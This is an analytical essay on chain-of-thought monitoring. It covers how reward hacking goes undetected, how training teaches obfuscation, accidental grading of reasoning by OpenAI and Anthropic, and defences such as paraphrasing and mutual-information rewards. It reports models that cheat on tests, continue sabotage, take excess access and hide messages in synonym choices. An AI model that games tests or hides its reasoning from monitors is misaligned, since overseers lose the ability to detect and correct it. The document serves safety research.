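Suppose, using invented numbers, the library's agent produces 1,000 changes that pass their tests, but in 100 of them the code merely returns the expected result. In 60 of those 100, the agent mentions the shortcut and the monitor flags the change. The monitor also flags 9 of the other 900 changes, perhaps because the agent considered the shortcut and decided against it.

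The monitor flagged 69 changes, and 60 of them are cheats. The probability that a change is a cheat therefore rises from 10% to 60 ÷ 69, or 87%, if it is flagged. Of the 931 changes the monitor did not flag, 40 are cheats, so the probability falls to 40 ÷ 931, or 4.3%, for an unflagged change. Stopping flagged changes would be justified, but accepting every unflagged one would still let in 40 of the 100 cheats.

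This shortcut takes almost no reasoning, so the agent may mention it much less often. If it gives itself away in only 10 of the 100 cases, silence hardly changes the odds:

| | Cheats flagged | Honest changes flagged | Probability of cheating after a flag | Probability of cheating after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent often mentions the shortcut | 60% | 1% | 87% | 4.3% |
| Agent rarely mentions it | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9.2% |
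| Rates from METR's test with clues | 99.3% | 3.8% | 74% | 0.08% |

The last row shows that silence can be strong evidence. METR's monitor missed only 0.7% of the runs in which a model had used a clue. At that rate, with the same 10% starting point, silence would leave less than one chance in a thousand that the agent had cheated, making it stronger evidence than a flag. Its strength depends on how often an agent that cheats leaves no trace in the text. METR's problems were too hard for the models and the clues took some working out, so there was usually something in the text to find. The library's agent can copy a date without working anything out, so it may leave no trace.

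In the invented case, the monitor would have to catch over 99% of the cheats to reduce the chance of cheating in an unflagged transcript to one in a thousand. The library can't measure the catch rate from its unflagged transcripts, because the missed cheats look like the rest of them. It would have to plant cases in which it knows the agent cheated, then assume that unplanned cheating is about as easy to detect.

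Collecting more clean transcripts may not help either. Many transcripts without any mention of shortcuts are good evidence that the agent takes few of them, if it mentions its shortcuts at random. But if the agent has a preference that never appears in the text, every transcript would be clean, and collecting more would add no evidence.

If an agent reasons about its monitor, a chain of thought with no sign of misbehavior would be even weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the model's scenario "metagaming", and has seen it increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but it is a prerequisite for getting around a monitor, and OpenAI warns that it may not stay legible in the chain of thought. Training can also teach a model to leave out incriminating sentences.

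A flag is good evidence that something happened but weaker evidence of why, for the reasons Schoen gives. This is enough for most of the library's purposes, since the library can reject the change first and investigate the motive later.

### Did anyone promise more?

Korbak and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They write that monitoring "is not a panacea" and that it "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety" when a model has no need to think out loud. Since their proposal disclaims these guarantees, it would be unfair to fault it for lacking them. The criticism applies to anyone who treats a clean chain of thought as a guarantee of safety.

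OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* likewise presents monitoring as one of several layers, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. In the library example, suppose hidden tests with other loan dates catch 80% of the cheats, including 80% of those the monitor missed. Then 8 of the 40 unflagged cheats remain, alongside the 891 honest changes that the monitor cleared, and the risk that a cleared change is a cheat falls from 4.3% to 0.9%. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, which is plausible here because a hidden test doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its chain of thought.

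Much of the evidence against chains of thought also comes from easy cases. Korbak and colleagues complain that tests of faithfulness typically use simple question answering and do not separate what a model needs to write from what it merely tends to write. A model that takes a hint on a multiple-choice question does not need to mention it, but it would probably have to write out a long plan to deceive a reviewer. The failure rates in hint studies may therefore exaggerate how often a monitor would miss such a plan. This argument does not cover every case, because in the thyroid diagnoses of Bürger and colleagues, the model did not mention the patient's sex even when it needed its reasoning to reach the answer.

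The comparison is also uneven because it sets measured failures of chain-of-thought monitoring against the intended properties of cognitive emulation. No published CoEm has been shown to provide any of the five guarantees, and early readers of Conjecture's post doubted that the guarantees would follow from the design. One commenter argued that building an AI from several components does not by itself make it interpretable. Interpretability would have to be demonstrated for a specific architecture, and a system's writing out its plans does not demonstrate it. Another commenter asked whether building systems that are as safe as humans, and for the same reasons, would first require understanding why humans are safe when they are.

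A CoEm's engineers would also have had to measure how often their method failed. Even if they had built the library's agent from separate components and marked the Magic, someone would still have had to check for influences that bypassed the marks, probably by planting an answer in the test and seeing whether it turned up in the code. Researchers already run this kind of check on chains of thought, and the miss rates that critics cite come from those checks.

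## How does training change what a chain of thought reveals?

A monitor's miss rate applies only to the version of the model it was measured on. After further training, the model's chain of thought may mention its shortcuts less often, even if nobody has graded the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning acts on the reasoning and the answer together. When the library's coding agent attempts a task, it produces one string of tokens, with the chain of thought first and the code and the message to the user after it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write out the update for a method much like DeepSeek's. In their set-up it comes to

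change in weights ∝ sum over attempts of [advantage × sum over all tokens of the gradient of log P(token)]

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make a token more likely. The advantage here is the attempt's reward minus the mean reward of its group. Because the inner sum covers every token, rewarding outcomes also changes the chain of thought. These changes can remove signs of misbehaviour in several ways.

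| Route | What the developer scores or chooses | What can happen to the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure | The reasoning, on purpose | Text that the monitor flags becomes rarer |
| Spillover | The answer only | Habits learned for the answer carry over to the reasoning |
| Accidental grading | The reasoning, through a software error | The same as under direct pressure, but in part of the training only |
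| Inheritance | Older transcripts for a new model to imitate | The new model copies the older model's omissions |
| Selection across runs | Which tasks to repair, or which model to keep | Cheating that the monitor misses survives |
| Misspecified reward | The answer, by a faulty standard | The reasoning stays on the stated task while the output departs from it |

### Putting the monitor's verdict into the reward

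Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on direct pressure, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Their monitor read a model's chains of thought and reliably caught it cheating on coding tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* later found, on a wider set of tests, that monitors generally do far better when they read the reasoning than when they see only actions and outputs.

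Baker and colleagues then reduced the reward for an attempt when the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model learned obfuscation, meaning that it could keep cheating without showing signs of it in its chain of thought.

Suppose, for example, that the library gives its coding agent a reward of 1 for passing the tests and subtracts 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning. A genuine repair of the calendar succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. A shortcut earns 1 − 1 = 0 if the agent writes about it and 1 if the agent doesn't.

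The penalty does some good, because an honest repair now earns more reward than an announced shortcut. The agent will learn to repair the calendar if it never tries an unannounced shortcut, but if it tries one even occasionally, the algorithm will make that behaviour more common because it earns the most reward. Either way, the number of flags from the monitor falls towards zero, so the library can't tell from them which behaviour the agent has learned.

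Yan and Hewitt cite five papers, including Baker's, in which training pressure from a monitor lowered monitorability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* acknowledges this risk but argues that obfuscation is not inevitable, because training can also reward a model for informative reasoning.

Direct pressure probably does not affect all reasoning equally. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicts that such training will mostly change a model's tendency to write things down. It should do less to help the model do work that needs a chain of thought without visible reasoning. On that view, training could easily remove a remark like "Let's hack" but would less easily remove a long plan to deceive a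 reviewer. The post offers no experiment to support this judgement about the mechanism.

OpenAI has committed not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues restated this commitment in the company's post on CoT controllability, which is how often a model can change its reasoning when told to. The commitment covers only what OpenAI does deliberately, so it can't cover pressure that reaches the chain of thought through training on the answer or through a mistake.

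### Grading only the answer

If the library penalizes the agent only for admitting to a shortcut in its final message, the agent may also become less candid in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Jacob Drori and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that grading the output alone can have this effect.

The update rule is another cause. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts and takes the shortcut in eight of them. In six of those eight, the agent states the shortcut in its reasoning, and in five of those six it also admits the shortcut in its final message. In the other two, it mentions the shortcut in neither place. A grader who sees only final messages gives 0 to the five attempts with admissions and 1 to the remaining eleven, for a mean of about 0.69.

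| What the reasoning contains | Attempts | Mean reward | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the shortcut | 6 | 0.17 | −0.52 |
| Takes the shortcut without stating it | 2 | 1.00 | +0.31 |
| Repairs the calendar | 8 | 1.00 | +0.31 |

Reasoning that states the shortcut tends to lead to messages that admit it, and those messages lose reward. The algorithm scales every token's update by its attempt's advantage, so on average it makes such reasoning less likely, even though the grader never reads it. An attempt that takes the shortcut without stating it is reinforced exactly as much as an honest repair.

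Estimates of the size of this effect in commercial models are mostly opinion. In an appendix to Redwood's post, a Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. In his view, Anthropic's models don't strongly separate thinking from answering and sometimes reason in the answer, so graders end up scoring that reasoning, and what the models learn from the scores carries over to the chain of thought. He thinks this matters more than the accidents in which Anthropic's graders saw the chain of thought itself.

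The simplest precaution is to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, but this doesn't prevent spillover, in which training on the final answer also changes the chain of thought. A developer could weaken this link, perhaps by using different weights for the chain of thought and the answer, but would then no longer be training the usual single model.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

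Even the simple precaution of keeping chains of thought from graders has proved hard to follow. In May 2026, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Investigating the Consequences of Accidentally Grading CoT During RL* that some graders had access to the chains of thought of several recent models. They found these errors by running an automatic detection system they had built on past training runs.

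Redwood Research, an outside group, reported in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this pressure.

To look for damage, OpenAI compared the rewards given by graders that could see the reasoning with those given by graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked the monitorability score from Guan and colleagues' tests, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score did not change, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

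Redwood judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It had two reasons for keeping some of that concern. The comparison of graders was fairly coarse, because two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, and an effect on 1% of scores could go unnoticed in that noise. And in a very large training run a tiny effect can still add up. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which gives

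1% × 1.5% × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1,500,000,000 affected tokens

Redwood estimates that almost all published research on how quickly training damages monitorability uses less reinforcement learning than that, and weaker models. OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought in its own experiments, and all but one of these had more affected samples than any of the released models. The experiments are good evidence about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rarer property might respond differently.

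Redwood illustrated this with a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall. If the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing anything else in its reasoning. The monitorability score would not change, because no standard test covers something so rare. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things at perhaps 3%.

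Such a model's chain of thought might still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because planning the act would take reasoning. But developers would lose the early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

Anthropic's accidents affected more models. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (complete attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic did not know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the update.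 Redwood's review gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic's update gives it only for Mythos Preview.

According to Redwood's post, this is Anthropic's third such incident. An earlier error had exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. For Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

Anthropic later found more leaks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates. By then, Anthropic had more than once believed the problem was almost solved. The August estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the April one, but the two may not be comparable because the August figures count only the exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on. Mowshowitz says the August figures are also lower bounds.

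Redwood had suggested that someone could have caught the 8% error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received. The chance that n random samples contain no exposed episode, when a share p of episodes is exposed, is (1 − p)ⁿ. Applied to the August estimates, it shows how well that inspection would have worked for each model:

| Model | Episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples would miss the error |
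|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 82% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 6% |

So a few hours' work would very likely have protected Mythos Preview, as Redwood said, but probably not Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Anthropic aims to bring exposure below 0.1% with its new controls, according to a news story on the investor site Webull. Confirming that with 95% confidence by random inspection would take about 3,000 samples with no leaks. Redwood also proposed an automatic check that scales much better than reading samples. In this check, engineers alter only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and see whether the reward changes.

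OpenAI found no loss of monitorability. Anthropic concluded, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a secret side task while doing its official one. Anthropic did not find that the reasoning had become less faithful. The results may differ because a larger share of Anthropic's episodes was exposed, 5.1% against OpenAI's 1.5%, but the companies also use different models, graders and tests.

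Other results for Mythos Preview are suggestive at best. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test that started the model partway through work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. The later of two versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, and when it did, its outputs were much more likely to be unfaithful to its reasoning. Nobody trained a second Mythos Preview without the error, so it is unknown whether the exposure caused this. One reassuring result, which Anthropic reported in April, is that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems. In mathematics at least, then, the model was not hiding information in its choice of words, though this test can't detect whether a model leaves something out of its reasoning.

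### Transcripts from older models

A developer that fixes its graders may still pass the effects of the old ones on to new models. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had it imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had been trained the same way on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic called this the main indirect pressure it knew of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks. The filters that selected some of the transcripts could also read the chains of thought, so a transcript's reasoning could determine whether the new model learned from it.

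According to Redwood's review, OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, and the habits they inherit could plausibly matter more than the 1.5% of attempts that a grader scored by mistake. One reader of the review suggested that imitation might do harm even if the old model was perfectly monitorable, because a model that starts by copying presentable reasoning may keep producing it when it would otherwise have learned to think openly about misbehaving. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice, since a model with no reasoning to copy might fall back on the style of ordinary answers, which is not much more candid.

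Accidental grading is harder to undo because later models can inherit its effects. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's leaks have permanently made its future models' chains of thought less reliable, even if it has now fixed every error. "Permanently" is a strong word, since nobody has measured the effect across generations of models. A company could also begin again from transcripts that predate the leaks, though those would come from weaker models.

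### Repairing what the monitor finds

Developers also use monitors to decide what to do next. OpenAI has said it uses chain-of-thought monitors to flag risky actions and misalignment while training and evaluating its upcoming Astra model, according to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…* (2026). Suppose the library does the same. It finds that its agent can cheat on 100 training tasks and mentions the shortcut in 80 of them. The monitor flags those 80, engineers repair the tests, and the library trains a new agent from scratch.

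Cheating earns the new agent reward on only 20 tasks, which is an improvement. But those are the tasks where the old agent cheated without mentioning it. If the new agent does the same, the monitor that used to detect 80% of the cheating will detect none of it, and the library may conclude that it has solved the problem.

The same can happen when a developer chooses between finished models. Suppose one agent cheats in 10% of its tasks and mentions it in 90% of those cases, so the monitor flags 9% of its tasks. Another cheats in 12% and mentions it in 25% of those cases, so the monitor flags only 3%. Choosing the agent with fewer flags would mean choosing the one that cheats more. A promise not to train against the monitor would not prevent this, because the monitor's verdicts were never part of the training reward.

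Redwood's post argues that selecting against observed reward hacking might push a model towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected. A commenter on *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic* worries more about developers who leave the cheating in place and later train the model against the examples their monitor caught. The commenter would rather restart the run with repaired tasks. This is better because it stops rewarding the known shortcuts instead of punishing candid descriptions of them, but as the library's case shows, it still selects against the hacking that was observed.

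According to its April update, Anthropic does not train directly on the verdicts of its training monitors, its audits or its monitors for deployed models, though it admits that their findings inform training indirectly. When one of them finds a problem, engineers build a simple separate test that reproduces it, develop a remedy against that test, and take the actual training data from a third source. Engineers do not use the original monitors or audits in this process, so these can serve as an independent check afterwards. For subtler problems, Anthropic tries to find the root cause first. It has deliberately left at least one such problem, unwanted whistleblowing, uncorrected because it had not yet done so.

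Anthropic also added training tasks that reward the model only for avoiding behaviour such as taking more access than it has permission for, which early internal use of Mythos Preview had revealed. The model gets no reward for finishing the work. In the library's scheme, an agent that took an unannounced shortcut earned a full point because it had passed the tests. Without a point for passing, hiding the shortcut earns no such reward.

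These precautions should weaken selection but can't eliminate it, because Anthropic still learns about problems mainly from the monitors, and a problem that no monitor detects doesn't get fixed. The strength of the remaining selection is unknown. The case for this route rests on reasoning about how selection works and lacks the kind of experiment that supports the case against direct pressure.

### A faulty reward, with nobody grading the reasoning

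In an October 2026 experiment, Yan and Hewitt removed all the pressures that come from a monitor and asked what happens to a chain of thought when developers reward the wrong outcome. Developers are bound to do this sometimes, since nobody can write perfect graders for complicated tasks.

Each of three tasks had a true reward, which matched the instructions, and a misspecified reward, which favoured something else. Two copies of the same model were then trained on identical prompts, one with each reward.

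- *Length.* The model had to write a response within a word limit. The misspecified reward paid only for responses that exceeded the limit.
- *Judging.* The model divided one point between two responses, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model, which people had rated as equally good. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the misspecified reward for giving 0.9 to Gemini.
- *Coding.* The true reward paid for a program that passed all ten tests. The misspecified reward paid only if the program passed at least one test and failed at least one.

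The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron. Afterwards another language model, gpt-5.6-luna, read the task's stated intent, the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the output. It judged whether the model being monitored was pursuing an aim other than the stated one.

| Task | Cheating after the true reward | Cheating after the misspecified reward | Monitorability score |
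|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| Average | 5% | 87% | 0.13 |

The score is a version of Guan and colleagues' g-mean², which combines the rate of catching cheats with the rate of correctly leaving honest runs unflagged. A monitor that flagged runs by coin toss would have scored at least 0.25. The monitor did worse mainly because it flagged, on average, only 18% of the runs in which a model cheated. If the monitor in the previous example with 1,000 changes had caught 18% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest changes, the probability that an unflagged change was a cheat would have been 8.4%, compared with 10% before monitoring.

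The chains of thought show why the monitor flagged so little. On the length task, models reasoned mainly about keeping within the limit and then wrote up to three times the permitted number of words. On the judging task, they rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to examine. When the two gpt-oss models drafted their program in the chain of thought, the monitor could check the draft and caught bad code, which is why the coding scores vary so much.

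Training had not penalised these models for honest reasoning, so it gave them no incentive to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons about what its prompt contains, while training adjusts its output towards whatever earns reward. The prompt mentioned a word limit, and the models could earn the reward without mentioning anything else in their reasoning. Direct pressure on the reasoning removes signs of cheating that were once in the text, but here those signs mostly never appear, so a developer watching for a drop in candour during training might not see one.

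Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that long responses no longer broke an instruction. The average score on the length task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, so the contradiction between the prompt and the reward was not the cause. The score fell for gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron but rose for gpt-oss-120b, because that model listed many topics to cover and the monitor treated the list as a sign of a long response.

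Replacing the gpt-4.1-mini monitor with the much stronger gpt-5.6-luna raised the average score by 0.09. The entire gain came from the length and coding tasks, where the text contained evidence for a monitor to find.

The written reasoning still affected the response, however. Yan and Hewitt gave chains of thought from the length task to the original model, which had never trained on the misspecified reward, and let it write the response. It exceeded the limit about as often as it did with chains of thought from models they had trained to state the faulty goal. A long list of topics in the reasoning leads to a long response whether or not the reasoning mentions the word limit. As with the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses of Bürger and colleagues, the cause affected the output through the written reasoning without being stated there as a reason.

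There are good reasons not to apply the 18% figure to commercial models. Yan and Hewitt's largest model has 120 billion parameters, and they trained only a small set of added weights, for between 120 and 800 steps. Their rewards were also more perverse than most real mistakes. On the coding task, a correct program received no reward, whereas the library's flawed test rewards the agent equally for repairing the calendar and for returning the expected date. The judging task is a fairer comparison, since an even split still received 0.6 of the full reward under the faulty standard, and that task had the lowest scores. The monitor's task was also artificially hard in one respect, because anyone who could see the output could have counted the words, though a developer who doesn't know that the reward is faulty might not think to do so.

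Evidence about the other routes has similar limits. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies models whose reasoning has lost information through compression, pressure to evade a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. All of them are model organisms, meaning models deliberately given a fault for research, and the paper leaves open whether its results extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic concern natural failures in strong models, but neither company has published a full comparison with an otherwise identical model unaffected by the error.

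Yan and Hewitt's result nevertheless casts doubt on a common way of measuring a monitor. Most tests plant a clue in the prompt, as METR's did, and a model that uses the clue often mentions it, so the monitor can succeed by matching that mention to the clue. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the model learned to cheat during training and the prompts contained no clue. If the library estimated its monitor's catch rate by planting answers in test files, the estimate could be far higher than the monitor's actual catch rate for a cheating habit the agent had learned from a faulty reward.

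## Should reasoning be trained to be legible or left alone?

A CoEm's engineers have to shape each reasoning component until it works in steps a person could take, whereas Korbak and colleagues mostly want developers not to grade the chain of thought. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a model whose chain of thought was graded learned to hide its cheating. If shaping reasoning always has this effect, Conjecture's method would destroy the legibility it was meant to produce.

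### The case for leaving it alone

OpenAI has committed not to put direct optimization pressure on its models' reasoning. In a May 2026 announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company called chain-of-thought monitors "a key layer of defense" and said more narrowly that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. A reward for plain English would fit that narrower wording but break the commitment, because it would put direct pressure on the reasoning. Keeping the commitment requires keeping chains of thought away from automated graders, and OpenAI repaired the reward code that had let some graders see them.

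The rule matters more as OpenAI relies more on monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, partly to expand its monitoring coverage.

Developers also seem to lose little so far by leaving the reasoning alone, since OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. OpenAI also found two ways to learn more from the reasoning without training it. A developer can run a smaller model for longer, which can match a larger model's ability and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The developer can also ask the model follow-up questions and monitor the reasoning behind its replies. But rewarding outcomes still changes reasoning that nobody grades, and Yan and Hewitt's faulty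 rewards left very little in the reasoning for a monitor to find.

Korbak and colleagues made an exception for process supervision that greatly improves a model's goals while reducing monitorability only slightly. They thought it "plausible, though far from clear" that some forms would do this. Process supervision could also help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. For example, a reviewer can check each step of the argument for the library's 50-year archive plan, even though no test can show whether the plan is sound.

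Suppose the library's coding agent cheats on 10% of its tasks and the monitor catches 60% of the cheating. Process supervision then cuts the cheating to 2% of tasks, but the monitor catches only 30% of it. Undetected cheating falls from 4% of tasks to 1.4%, so the library should accept the trade.

However, the library sees only that flags have fallen from 6% of tasks to 0.6%. Flags would fall just as far if the agent still cheated in 10% of tasks and the monitor now caught only 6% of that cheating. Undetected cheating would then have risen to 9.4% of tasks. The library needs evidence from outside the chain of thought, such as hidden tests, to tell the two cases apart. The exception is therefore hardest to apply to tasks whose results nobody can easily check, which is where process supervision has most to offer.

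### Would the same pressure break a CoEm?

No one has published a CoEm to test this on. But suppose the library's agent has separate components for reading the failed test, finding the faulty code, comparing it with the calendar and writing the correction. The components pass one another notes in English, which an auditor reads.

If engineers reward all the components together whenever the tests pass, the notes can turn into a private code. The component that reads the test has access to the expected date, and its wording varies slightly between attempts. Occasionally a particular wording happens to precede a correction that returns that date, and the reward makes both the wording and the response to it more likely. Nine choices between two synonyms give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, enough to identify any of the at most 366 dates in a known year, while an auditor would see an ordinary note about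 February.

Korbak and colleagues base their warning about a drift from legible English partly on a 2020 paper by Lazaridou and colleagues on agents that communicate with each other. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites later evidence, some of it from studies of colluding agents, that models can hide information in harmless-looking text. Ought's warning that parts can lose their meanings when they are scored jointly also applies.

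Engineers could avoid outcome rewards and train each component to imitate the notes of programmers who think aloud. But a component can learn to write such notes without working the way they describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition while using a different one. A grader that compares the component's notes with human ones would give full marks to a component that found a fault in the code some other way and then wrote convincing notes. Engineers could change a note and see whether the component's correction changes too. If it does, later steps depend on the note, but the test would not show how the component arrived at what it wrote.

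Audits create selection pressure even if no component is trained on their results. Leaks that the audit misses survive, as the unflagged cheating did in the library's repaired training tasks. Engineers who revise a design until it passes may only hide a leak from the audit. Korbak and colleagues warn of a similar "evolutionary pressure" on chains of thought. Conjecture's engineers would have faced it each time they decided which "AI macros" to keep.

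A defender of CoEm can answer the argument about private codes by dropping the joint reward, since Conjecture planned to train models for specific tasks anyway. A component rewarded only for finding the right line of code gets no extra reward for passing a hidden date to the next component. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that models obfuscated their reasoning when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. That conflict can't arise if engineers grade only the step, because there is only one reward.

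Narrow interfaces offer a different protection, because engineers can design messages too small to carry the secret. If the component that finds the fault can return only one of eight file names, each message carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while naming a day of the year takes about 8.5. But three such messages would be enough, as would a single line number between 1 and 1,000, which carries almost 10 bits. The engineers therefore have to add up everything that passes between the components. The total gives them an upper limit on hidden communication before the system runs, which no one can get by reading free text.

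Some messages have to be written in sentences, which another model could paraphrase to disrupt hidden codes. A reader of a forum post on OpenAI's obfuscation experiment proposed this after noticing that the model had begun to drop words like "the" and "is", which the reader saw as a possible first step towards hidden messages. The paraphrasing model would reword each sentence as it appears and replace any unclear one with the word "REMOVED". This would remove a code based on the choice of synonyms, but not one based on which facts a message mentions. The paraphrasing model would also have to stay out of the joint training, or it could learn the code too.

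Engineers can also have subquestions answered in separate contexts. Yan and Hewitt report that Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this in 2023 and got more transparent steps, although the method mainly suits tasks that divide naturally. The library's date calculation is one such task. A component asked how many days February had in 2024 would not have access to the test, so it couldn't copy the expected date, however it worked inside. But deciding which of several thousand lines to change does not divide well, and a CoEm would most need a language model for that task.

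So training pressure doesn't have to break a CoEm. Its engineers have protections that are unavailable to someone training a single large network, where the reasoning and the answer share weights and context. But these protections don't solve the problem of imitation, and they reduce selection only if engineers reserve some audits for a final check. They also stop the components from learning from their joint results, which is how end-to-end systems came to outperform structured ones. A company behind its competitors would therefore be tempted to tune the whole system together.

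### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Developers might be able to shape a model's reasoning without grading its content. Earlier researchers rewarded models directly when a monitor read them correctly, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* suggests that a right-or-wrong verdict gave the model too little information about how to change its reasoning. The paper's own method uses no monitor and no examples of bad behaviour, so the model gets no information about a particular monitor that it could learn to evade.

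The method rewards mutual information between the chain of thought Z and the output O, given the prompt X:

I(O; Z | X) = uncertainty about O given X − uncertainty about O given X and Z

Suppose the library's agent repairs the calendar in half its attempts and takes the shortcut in the other half. Someone who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. The mutual information between the reasoning and the result is one bit if the reasoning always shows which the agent will do, and zero if each kind of reasoning is followed by each result equally often.

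To estimate this for real outputs, the researchers sample several attempts at the same prompt and ask how much likelier each output is after its own chain of thought than after a typical one from the group:

reward = [log P(output | own reasoning) − log(mean of P(output | each reasoning in the group))] ÷ output length

Suppose one of four attempts ends in a one-token output. The model gives that output a probability of 0.8 after that attempt's own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The mean is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. The researchers ignore differences among the most informative quarter of attempts, so the training concentrates on the rest.

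Mutual information measures prediction regardless of meaning. An agent that wrote "repair the calendar" before every shortcut and "return the expected date" before every repair would also score one bit. To discourage such private codes, the researchers limit how far the model's outputs after a given chain of thought may move from the original model's. If a passage about leap years used to lead to a repaired calendar, it must mostly still do so. They measure this movement with a statistic called the χ² divergence. The model can still change which chains of thought it writes.

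A model can therefore become more predictable in two ways, which the paper calls revelation and replacement, and the objective rewards both equally. Under revelation, the library's agent would still return the expected date but would say so in its reasoning. Under replacement, it would write different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, such as a paragraph about leap years followed by a proper repair.

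In one experiment, the researchers first compressed a model's reasoning by training GPT-OSS-120B on hard science questions with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long responses. The median chain of thought on a related test shrank from 881 tokens to 261. A language model scored coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, and the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Training for mutual information then raised the score to 3.657, recovering 56% of the loss, while the median length grew only to 384 tokens.

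On AIME competition problems, the same training recovered only 24% of the loss. Compression had also cut accuracy on these problems from 78% to 59%, and the new training raised it only to 64%. There is also some doubt about the 56% figure, because a comparison in the appendix lists the same setting at 3.465, slightly below the compressed model's 3.480, without an explanation for the difference.

A coding experiment is closer to the library's problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor. On new problems, it cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After training for mutual information, the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheats. False alarms on honest attempts rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of programs that passed every test rose from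 11.2% to 48.6%.

Without the limit on private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheats, 54.5%, but also flagged 20.1% of the honest attempts. Only 20.7% of the programs were correct, since many of the former cheats had become ordinary failures.

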